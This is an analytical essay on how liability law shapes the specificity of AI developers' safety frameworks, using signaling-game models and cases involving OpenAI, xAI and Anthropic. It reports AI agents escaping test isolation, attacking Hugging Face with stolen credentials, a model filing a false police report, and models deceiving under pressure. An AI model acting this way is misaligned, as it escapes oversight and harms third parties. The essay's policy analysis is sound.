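When enforcement is error-prone, the same law could leave frameworks either informative or useless. Suppose that all careless developers are vague, while some careful ones are specific and others are vague. A careful developer earns 35 by being specific, and it earns the same by being vague if readers think a vague developer has a 35 percent chance of being careful. That happens when about 64 percent of careful developers are specific. If more of them are specific, readers think worse of vague developers, so the remaining careful ones gain by becoming specific too. If fewer are, the specific ones gain by becoming vague.

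An even balance is therefore unlikely to last. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated learners in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*. All four of their algorithms reliably settled in games that had both a pooling and a separating equilibrium. In games whose only equilibrium mixed the two, three of the four never settled, and the other did so only in some runs. Companies do not learn the way these algorithms do, but the logic is similar enough to suggest that an industry's starting point matters. If most careful developers already had specific frameworks when liability took effect, they might keep them, while an industry that began with vague frameworks might keep those under the same law.

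A legislature that raised the penalty to discourage vague frameworks could make separation impossible under error-prone enforcement. Doubling *F* to 400 raises the cost of being specific to 125 for a careful developer and 245 for a careless one. Even the careful developer's cost then exceeds the 100 it could earn by being specific.

Under error-prone enforcement, no penalty of any size makes separation the only outcome. The careless developer's expected loss *qF* must be at least 95 to deter copying, and the careful developer's must be less than 35 to break the vague pool. Because a larger penalty raises both losses in proportion, both conditions can hold only if careful developers face less than about 37 percent of the careless developers' chance of a breach finding. They face 50 percent of it under error-prone enforcement and about 8 percent under accurate enforcement.

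Greater distrust of developers can break up the vague pool even under error-prone enforcement, where a higher penalty cannot. If the share of careful developers falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the payoff from staying in the pool is only 30, and a careful developer can get 35 by being specific. Under accurate enforcement, the pool survives once at least 85 percent of developers are careful, because careful developers already have nearly all the trust that specific wording could win them. Frameworks may therefore be least informative in an industry that readers already trust.

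These results rely on the intuitive criterion, which has its critics. Kreps and Sobel explain that it compares what a sender could gain with its payoff in the current equilibrium, but the sender can't count on that payoff if the equilibrium itself is in doubt. They describe an alternative by George Mailath and colleagues, in which readers interpret an unexpected message, where possible, as an attempt to move to a different equilibrium that the sender prefers. Both tests give the same answer here. A careful developer would want to move to separation under accurate enforcement, where it would earn 85 instead of 60, but not under error-prone enforcement, where it would earn only 35.

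### What readers lose when both types hedge

We can measure the value of a signal by how much it improves readers' decisions. Suppose a hospital gains 10 if it buys from a careful developer and loses 20 if it buys from a careless one. If frameworks reveal nothing, buying would bring an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the hospital doesn't buy and gets 0. If the types separate, it buys only from careful developers and gains an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The hospital is therefore 6 worse off under pooling, entirely because it misses the good purchases.

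The loss from pooling depends on how much the information would change what buyers do. If 90 percent of developers were careful, the hospital would buy anyway and gain 7 on average, only 2 less than under separation. The loss is greatest when a buyer is close to indifferent about buying, which for this hospital is when two-thirds of developers are careful.

The gain also has to be weighed against its cost. Under accurate enforcement, careful developers pay 15 each, an average of 9 across all developers, so two buyers like this hospital would gain enough to cover the cost. Under error-prone enforcement, the average cost is 39, and covering it would take seven such buyers. These figures overstate the cost because they count expected penalties as pure waste, although some of the money would go to the state or to people with valid claims. Even so, a policy that makes frameworks informative by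 exposing careful developers to frequent false findings could cost more than it is worth.

### Other reasons to leave a promise out

Reversed enforcement resembles an older explanation of why contracts have gaps. In *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (Spier, 1992), the party proposing a contract knows something the other does not, and leaving terms out may signal what it knows. Spier proved that when contracts are costly to draft or enforce, this private information makes them less complete than they would be if both sides knew everything.

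Rasmusen (2001) gives an example of the mechanism in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*. A professional athlete who asks for extra health insurance may lead the team to suspect an injury and offer less money, so the athlete doesn't ask, even if the insurance would have been worth more to the athlete than it cost the team. A developer might likewise leave out a detailed plan for what to do if a model escapes its control, because a customer could take the plan as a sign that an escape was likely.

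Different evidence would support each mechanism. With reversed enforcement, readers distrust specific wording because careless developers risk less by using it. In the athlete's case, the clause itself looks bad because the people who need it most are the most likely to ask for it. A developer with this second worry would be vague about embarrassing topics even if no court ever enforced a framework, but it could be definite about other topics, such as how often its board meets.

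Vagueness can also arise without any attempt to manage suspicion. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that when some parts of performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave other, verifiable parts unspecified. A developer that promised exactly 30 days of outside testing might meet that target by taking staff away from work that cannot be verified, such as investigating strange results, so readers might prefer a looser promise. Rasmusen's own explanation is that fine print takes effort to understand, so the other side may reject a complicated clause that would have helped it, and nobody bothers to propose one.

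In Corrao and colleagues' model, drafting costs alone explain vagueness. Even small drafting costs make it best to distinguish only a limited number of situations, while large costs of proving a breach do not have this effect by themselves. The model also explains why commercial contracts worth billions of dollars can be as imprecise as small ones. It therefore gives some reason to doubt that enforcement costs are behind every vague framework. But the enforcement costs in the model are only the costs of producing evidence. They exclude the risk of losing a case after trying to comply, which is what most worries a careful developer.

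### How far the results depend on the simplifications

With only two types, readers who rule out the careless type know that the developer is careful. Real developers vary more. Suppose there is also a middling type, worth 50 to readers, and that developers in the vague pool still earn 60. Under accurate enforcement, suppose the middling developer has a 15 percent chance of being found in breach, so that being specific costs it 35. Readers can't rule it out, because it would earn 65 if they mistook it for a careful developer. If they assume that a developer with a specific framework is middling, a careful developer would earn only 50 − 15 = 35 by being specific, so it stays vague and the pool that failed with two types survives. Kreps and Sobel note that with more than two types, economists often need stronger tests, under which readers attribute an unexpected message to the type with the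 most reason to send it. Such a test would break this pool, but it requires more sophisticated readers.

The model treats specificity as all or nothing, like Spence's lumps of education, but a developer can make only some of the commitments in a real framework specific. Suppose the cost is proportional to the share of commitments that are specific. Under error-prone enforcement, a framework that is 40 percent specific would cost a careful developer 26 and a careless one 50. The careless developer could then earn at most 50 by leaving the vague pool, less than the 60 it earns by staying, while the careful one could earn 74 by leaving. The pool therefore fails the intuitive criterion. Kreps and Sobel prove a general version of this result for sellers who can adjust both a signal and a price in small steps.

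Careful developers would then make 80 percent of their commitments specific, the smallest share that careless developers would not copy. They would earn 48, less than they earned in the pool. Kreps and Sobel find a similar result hard to believe, since it means owners of good cars must offer long warranties even if only 1 percent of cars are bad.

With partial specificity, a heavier penalty can make frameworks vaguer without making them less informative. With *F* at 400, careful developers could separate by making only about 41 percent of their commitments specific, so frameworks would be roughly half as specific as before. Readers would still learn as much, provided they notice the specific commitments that remain and understand what each type risked by making them. Partial specificity would not help under reversed enforcement, because every specific commitment would still cost a careful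 developer more than the other type.

The model also assumes that a developer knows its own type, but a company may not know whether its procedures will hold up under the pressure of a launch. Suppose that, under accurate enforcement, a careful developer thinks there is an even chance that it is careless. It then expects a breach finding with probability 0.325, which raises its expected cost of being specific from 15 to 70, so it would stay vague if other developers were vague. An overconfident careless developer would make the opposite mistake and write specific promises that it later broke. Specific wording is therefore a sign of confidence as well as care, and a confident developer may not be careful.

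Developers may also differ in how much they would lose from a breach. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies what happens when outsiders can't see this difference. In its main example, a company borrows money and chooses the interest rate it offers. If it defaults, a court seizes its assets, whose value only the company knows. In the model's units, a company known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50 percent interest and earn 0.25. If investors think its assets could be as low as 0.39, it offers 30 percent and earns 0.21, the same as the weaker company would. A more generous promise would not help, because a weaker borrower could make the same promise and default. Li proves that, under the intuitive criterion, every borrower earns only what the weakest possible borrower would. Similarly, a developer with unusually large legal exposure would get no extra trust for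 it unless readers could see it.

Costs may also vary for reasons that have little to do with care. A careful developer with dozens of models may face more risk than a careless one with two. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) studies signals whose cost is only imperfectly related to quality. It proposes a test somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion that avoids predicting separation where separation makes little sense. The weaker the link between care and cost, the less readers should conclude from either kind of wording.

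Readers also judge a developer by its conduct. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses signaling theory to argue that an AI company's explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot signal good intentions on their own. They have to fit with what the company does, and everything it visibly does is a potential signal. In the model, this evidence changes *p*, the probability readers assign to the developer being careful before they read its framework. Under error-prone enforcement, a careful developer writes specific promises instead of a vague framework only if *p* is below 35 percent. A careful developer with a strong safety record would therefore hedge, while an equally careful one with a poor reputation would write specific promises to repair it.

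## Whether liability weighs more heavily on careful developers

Legal risk gives careful developers a reason to hedge only if they could plausibly lose a case themselves. In the signaling model, a penalty can rule out hedging only if a careful developer's chance of being found in breach is below about 37 percent of a careless developer's. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI developers, and there are good arguments both that it is high and that it is low. Three disputes since 2025 give some idea of what gets a developer into legal trouble.

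### Breaking a promise and getting caught

A developer's chance of being found in breach depends on how likely it is to break a promise and how likely a broken promise is to lead to a finding. Suppose a careful developer has a 37.5 percent chance of breaking at least one specific promise, and a careless one has a 75 percent chance. If four in five breaches lead to a finding, their chances of being found in breach are 30 and 60 percent, the figures for error-prone enforcement. Now suppose the careless developer keeps few records and publishes little, so that only one in five of its breaches leads to a finding. Its chance falls to 15 percent, half that of the careful developer, although both are as likely to break a promise as before. This is the reversed case, in which hedging is the only stable outcome.

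A careful developer might break a promise fairly often because it has more chances to do so. A company that tests 30 versions of its models and follows its rules 99 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of at least one lapse. A company that tests only two versions and follows its rules 86 percent of the time has the same chance.

The careful company's lapses are also easier to find, because it writes down its test results and near misses and employs people who know the framework well enough to notice when colleagues depart from it. SB 53 protects staff who report a violation to the Attorney General, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Internal warnings can become evidence, and a company with no safety staff would have fewer of them. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General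 James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

SB 53 reduces this disparity by making every large developer report. Each must publish a summary of its risk assessments for a new model and of the steps it took to follow its framework. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the definition of an incident is so narrow that a developer may not have to report a model escaping its control if nobody is hurt. Whistleblower protection probably helps more, because staff at a careless company have more to report, but only if someone there knows what the framework requires.

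### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

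OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

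The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

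Much of the case against OpenAI came from its own disclosures. It rated the model High as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. A less cautious developer might have chosen a lower rating, and the dispute over safeguards would not have arisen. OpenAI also volunteered that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. A company that disclosed less would have given the Midas Project less evidence for its accusation. This is only weak evidence that liability weighs more heavily on careful developers, because a watchdog's accusation does a company much less harm than a breach finding.

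The dispute does not show whether OpenAI is a careful or a careless developer, because both kinds would publish the same explanation. A careful company might draft a clause badly and discover the problem when it first has to apply the clause, while a careless one might discover an ambiguity only when it needs an excuse.

This promise was also ambiguous rather than vague. It had two readings, and OpenAI had complied under only one. The ambiguity gave OpenAI a defense, but it also let critics allege that the company had broken the promise. OpenAI committed to making its meaning more explicit in future versions, so the pressure in this case was toward more definite wording. But the clearer promise will cover less, and it depends on an ability that OpenAI could not yet measure reliably. A lawyer can reduce legal exposure by narrowing a promise instead of making it vague.

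### A numerical limit at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a much more definite promise. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. The criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two. The following month, xAI released Grok 4 Fast. According to xAI's own model card, the model was below the limit when it reasoned before answering but above it when it did not.

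Anyone could discover this by comparing two public documents. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI did not risk a fine under it. If it had been, xAI might have argued that the limit applied to the model as a whole, not to each mode, but it would have had much less room to argue than OpenAI had over Codex.

The episode shows that specific wording doesn't prove a developer is careful. xAI set a lenient limit, allowing lies in almost half of all cases, and released the model even though one mode exceeded it. The signaling model predicts this behavior when there is no penalty. If SB 53 had been in force, the case would have been easy to prove, but only because xAI published the score. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessment results, and a summary can leave out an unfavorable score.

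### Claims beyond SB 53

SB 53's fines are small for the largest companies, so developers have more to fear from older, broader laws. Plaintiffs are already using several of them.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they can obtain | Is honesty a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: not following the framework | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | No, though it may reduce the fine |
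| SB 53: false or misleading statement | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| Unfair competition (California) | Public prosecutors, and those who lost money or property | Court orders and repayment; prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 per violation | No |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities, and people with a special injury | An order to end the nuisance, and sometimes damages | Not by itself |
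| Securities fraud | Investors and federal regulators | Damages or penalties | Usually, since most claims require intent or recklessness |
| Negligence and product liability | People whom the product harmed | Damages | No |

California's Unfair Competition Law is probably the most important of these for a framework. A statement can violate it by being likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it, and SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements does not apply. The penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a court may count many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. In the signaling model, a careless developer with a 60 percent chance of being found in breach must stand to lose about $158 million before it stops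 copying careful ones, which would take about 63,000 violations at $2,500 each.

Some lawsuits barely distinguish between developers. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over cyberattacks and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. One incident was a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had disclosed this incident in October 2026, which helped the plaintiffs sue the company. A company that never looked for such incidents would have had none to disclose, although the nonprofits could still have named it as a defendant.

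Executives may have more to lose personally than a corporate fine suggests. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to its residents. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General pleads the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief. Published text is therefore the only part of a case that a plaintiff can establish before seeing internal documents.

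People who suffer harm can also sue for negligence. The claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) include failure to warn and negligent undertaking. Under negligent undertaking, someone who volunteers to protect others can owe them a duty to do it with reasonable care. A published promise of outside testing might therefore give an injured person a claim that they would not have against a developer that had promised nothing. Failure to warn has the opposite effect, because it exposes developers to liability for not disclosing dangers they knew about or should have known about.

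Careful developers fare better under negligence law than under a duty to follow their own frameworks. A developer that cut its promised testing short for sensible reasons, but took other effective precautions, can credibly answer a claim that it failed to take reasonable care. Securities law protects honest developers because investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness. It also rewards vagueness, because American courts often dismiss claims over general optimism, which they treat as "puffery", meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

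### California's case against broad reassurance

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its agents. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were running on experimental models in tests that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

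In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta challenges OpenAI's broad assurances to the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, and ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so a company's unpublished rules can also create legal exposure.

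OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. In its statement, quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the company pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report that it had commissioned and published, and stronger safeguards across its research systems. It also objected to being singled out. Its spokesman, whom The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) names as Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

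If Bonta succeeds, general wording will protect developers less than it seems to. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" also appears in the general version of the hypothetical cyber promise, where a breach seemed hard to show. An unfair-competition claim avoids that difficulty because it depends on whether the statement was likely to mislead people, not on whether the company broke a definite promise. Words such as "constant" are especially risky because they describe a present fact that an accident can disprove. The discretionary version, in which a committee decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, gives a prosecutor much less to attack.

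However, OpenAI could not have avoided the whole case by writing differently about safety. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) divides the unfair-competition claims into creating a public nuisance, deceptive acts, and unfair acts such as developing highly capable models without matching safeguards. The deception claim is partly about misleading safety statements, and the rest concerns agents that gained access to other systems by impersonation or with stolen credentials. Most of the case is about conduct, which favors developers that take precautions.

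An accident also changes which developers are easiest to catch. Before one, outsiders depend mostly on what a developer chooses to reveal, so a candid developer is more exposed, as OpenAI was over Codex. Afterwards, the victim can come forward, staff may speak out and a prosecutor can demand records, so keeping quiet becomes less useful and may make matters worse. According to Xinhua, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A developer that never counted such incidents would have had no figure to give him, but he treats poor monitoring as a fault in itself. Even a subpoena does not guarantee full disclosure, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

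Liability as a whole probably does not fall more heavily on careful developers than on careless ones, because careless developers presumably have more accidents and the largest claims usually follow accidents. But careful developers also have accidents, most of the laws in the table do not excuse an honest mistake, and candor makes a case easier to bring. A careful developer's risk could well be more than 37 percent of a careless developer's. Of the model's five kinds of enforcement, the error-prone kind, in which both separation and hedging are possible, seems closest to present conditions. Three disputes are too few to be confident about this, and none of them has produced a judgment.

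Liability for broad reassurance would change the model's results, because the model assumes that vague wording carries no penalty. Suppose that error-prone enforcement imposed an expected penalty of 30 on either type of developer for vague wording. A careful developer in the vague pool would then keep only 30 of its 60, and could get 35 by being specific. A careless developer would still lose 25 by being specific, so only the careful one would have a reason to leave, and the pool would collapse. The two types would then separate almost completely. A careless developer that readers recognized as careless would lose 30 by staying vague and only 25 by copying careful developers' specific wording, so about 8 percent of careless developers would copy. Readers could still be 95 percent sure that a specific framework came from a careful developer.

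This happens only if the expected cost of vague wording exceeds 25 and every kind of vague wording carries that cost. If developers can replace "appropriate safeguards" with a sentence about a committee's discretion without facing liability for it, both types can hedge as before. Lawsuits over reassuring wording might then remove that wording without leading developers to write anything more definite.

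### Whether it is safer to say nothing

The most cautious response to a ban on misleading statements is to make fewer statements. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader objected that the risk of having a statement judged "materially false or misleading" encourages AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another pointed to the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and guessed that a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a statement fell outside it. The first reader replied that silence is probably still safer, especially for a company whose views differ from prevailing opinion.

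A user called tlevin replied that this would be a problem if the ban stood alone, but that SB 53 also requires developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. In tlevin's view, if companies must say something reasonably detailed, penalizing false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm. The objector accepted that the law as a whole might be beneficial, but pointed out that nothing requires a company to write blog posts or give interviews, so companies still have an incentive to keep quiet there.

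Both points seem right, and how much they matter depends on how much detail regulators demand. tlevin thought SB 53 "probably" requires enough detail, depending on how the state implements it. However, a framework that leaves the decisions to a committee's discretion may satisfy the law's loose wording. A careful developer could also set itself apart most easily through voluntary statements, for example by explaining that its tests revealed a danger its rivals have not mentioned, while a careless developer that ran no such tests loses nothing by staying silent.

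## Whether being specific puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage

The last step in the argument about liability is that a developer whose framework stays specific while its rivals hedge does worse than they do. The amount by which it does worse is its competitive penalty. If specific promises instead won it customers and staff, a careful developer might accept some legal risk to make them.

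### What makes up the penalty

A developer with a specific safety framework can fall behind for three reasons. It faces legal exposure that vague rivals avoid. A promise may force it to delay a release and lose sales. And readers may give it no credit for being specific, so nothing offsets these disadvantages.

A specific promise is responsible only for the delay it adds. Suppose a developer has promised 30 days of outside testing and learns all it wanted to know in 12. The promise then delays it by 18 days. But if it would have tested for 30 days anyway, the promise adds no delay. Even if a careless rival gets ahead in the meantime, the developer would have fallen just as far behind with a vague framework.

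In the signaling model, how much a careful developer loses by being specific depends on what readers infer. Under error-prone enforcement, specific wording costs it 65, while staying vague like everyone else earns it 60. If readers take a specific developer to be careful, it earns 100 − 65 = 35, which is 25 less than it would earn by staying vague. If readers still put the chance that it is careful at 0.6, it earns 60 − 65 = −5, which is 65 less. The laboratory subjects who copied what leaders did and ignored what they said suggest that the larger loss is a real possibility. Under accurate enforcement, a careful developer that readers recognized as careful would earn 25 more than its vague rivals.

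### When two careful developers choose

The penalty also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two careful developers each choose between a specific and a vague framework, with these payoffs:

| | Rival is specific | Rival is vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is specific** | 70 each | Developer 35, rival 65 |
| **Developer is vague** | Developer 65, rival 35 | 60 each |

A developer that is specific alone gets the 35 from the earlier calculation. Its vague rival gets 65, including 5 from customers who won't wait for the specific developer to finish testing. If both are specific, a court can compare two similar frameworks and may make fewer wrongful findings. Customers also have less reason to leave a developer in breach if its rival has made the same promises. If this cut the chance of a breach finding from 0.30 to 0.20 and the loss from 200 to 125, the expected loss would be 25. Adding 5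 for lost flexibility would bring the cost of being specific to 30, so each developer would get 70.

Both matching outcomes are stable. If both developers are specific, one that switched to hedging would lower its payoff from 70 to 65. If both are vague, one that became specific would drop from 60 to 35. Both would rather have 70, so they face a coordination problem.

However, each developer would need to be very confident that the other will be specific. If a developer thinks its rival will be specific with probability *x*, it expects to get 35 + 35*x* from being specific and 60 + 5*x* from being vague, so being specific is better only if *x* is above 5/6. A developer can avoid this guesswork by publishing a specific framework first. Its rival then does best to be specific too, and both get 70.

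Going first doesn't help if a developer gains too much by being vague while its rival is specific. Suppose the vague developer gets 80 instead of 65, because it wins 20 from its rival's customers during delays. Being vague is now better whatever the other developer does. This is a prisoner's dilemma whose only stable outcome is that both developers are vague and get 60 each, although each would get 70 if both were specific. The dilemma arises when a vague developer can take more than 10 from a specific one, because it then gets more than the 70 it would get by being specific too. The result also depends on specific wording costing less when both developers use it. If the cost stayed at 65, each would get only 35 when both were specific, so neither would want to be specific.

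### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing the training and release of models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic hoped other companies would follow its example, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

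On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. For more capable future models, it replaced lists of required controls, which it now considers "overly rigid", with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This makes the policy's wording vaguer, at least for future safeguards.

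The policy describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave a fuller explanation: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

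Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, put less weight on rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says the revision's main purpose was to fix design flaws. The old policy had worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable, as with safeguards against people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. But its later requirements implied protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models could reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years.

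He also thought that the promise was distorting the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more adequate, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. The signaling model leaves out this drawback of specific wording. A developer has a reason to shade its own assessment when the result can trigger a burdensome promise, so readers may get a definite commitment but less reliable information about the risk.

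### Whether the reason was liability or competition

Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky named legal liability as a reason for the change. The timing also makes this explanation less likely, because Karnofsky began pushing for the revision in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic addresses its duties under that law in a separate compliance document, so the Attorney General probably could not have enforced the promise to pause under SB 53. Lawyers may still have influenced the final wording, and a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to say so.

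Competition was a stated reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also cited competition in the filing for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that any slowdown had to happen across the industry. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings, which gives these statements some weight, but companies also tend to list every threat to the business they can think of.

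The episode therefore supports the claim that burdensome promises put a developer at a disadvantage, but not the claim that liability causes that disadvantage. Anthropic feared delay, and protection from lawsuits would not have removed that fear.

Karnofsky even doubts that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would also refuse a mutual slowdown, the problem is harder than in the two-developer game, where both developers prefer 70 to 60.

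### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In the version of the game where the lone vague developer gets 80, the developers could solve the problem by each promising to be specific as long as the other is. Both would then get 70, and one that broke the promise would get only 60 because the other would become vague too. This works only if each can tell whether the other is being specific.

An appendix to Anthropic's new policy contains promises of this type. The two that could require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

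| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
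| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to delay only when doing so would do little harm to its competitive position, either because nobody is close behind or because all its rivals are being careful too. In the appendix, it makes no promise to delay in a close race against even one careless rival, where delaying would set it back most. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky describes these promises as a way to signal intentions rather than an ambitious attempt to solve a coordination problem. He kept them loose because a stricter rule, such as pausing unless rivals could prove they were careful, might commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice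 that nobody thought wise.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published frameworks already referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's clause was among the more demanding. It let the company reduce its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

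The clauses limit competitive disadvantage by letting a developer drop an expensive safeguard that others don't have, though none of these frameworks openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason. But the least responsible company may then set the standard for everyone. Developers may also misjudge their rivals' safeguards, which are partly secret.

A clause like this could also increase legal exposure. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it will struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Showing that a rival's model would have caused the same harm anyway might not help either. They compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. In some jurisdictions, each mine's owner is liable even though precautions at one mine would not have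 saved the worker.

### What it costs to take a promise back

Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, a British nonprofit that studies AI governance, initially disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favorably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that the company had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use an existing escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

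That clause, which Anthropic had broadened in 2024, already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, but for future models it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

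The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credited the company with admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder. He concluded that only "statements of intent" remained. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

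Karnofsky objected to treating every loosened commitment as dishonorable. Had he expected people to react that way, he wrote, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy. Mowshowitz replied that anger at loosened commitments was what had enforced them. Both are describing the same tradeoff. A promise means little if a company can drop it without criticism, but the more criticism a company expects, the less it will promise. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post complained that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. If readers generally behave like this, they add to the competitive disadvantage of making specific promises.

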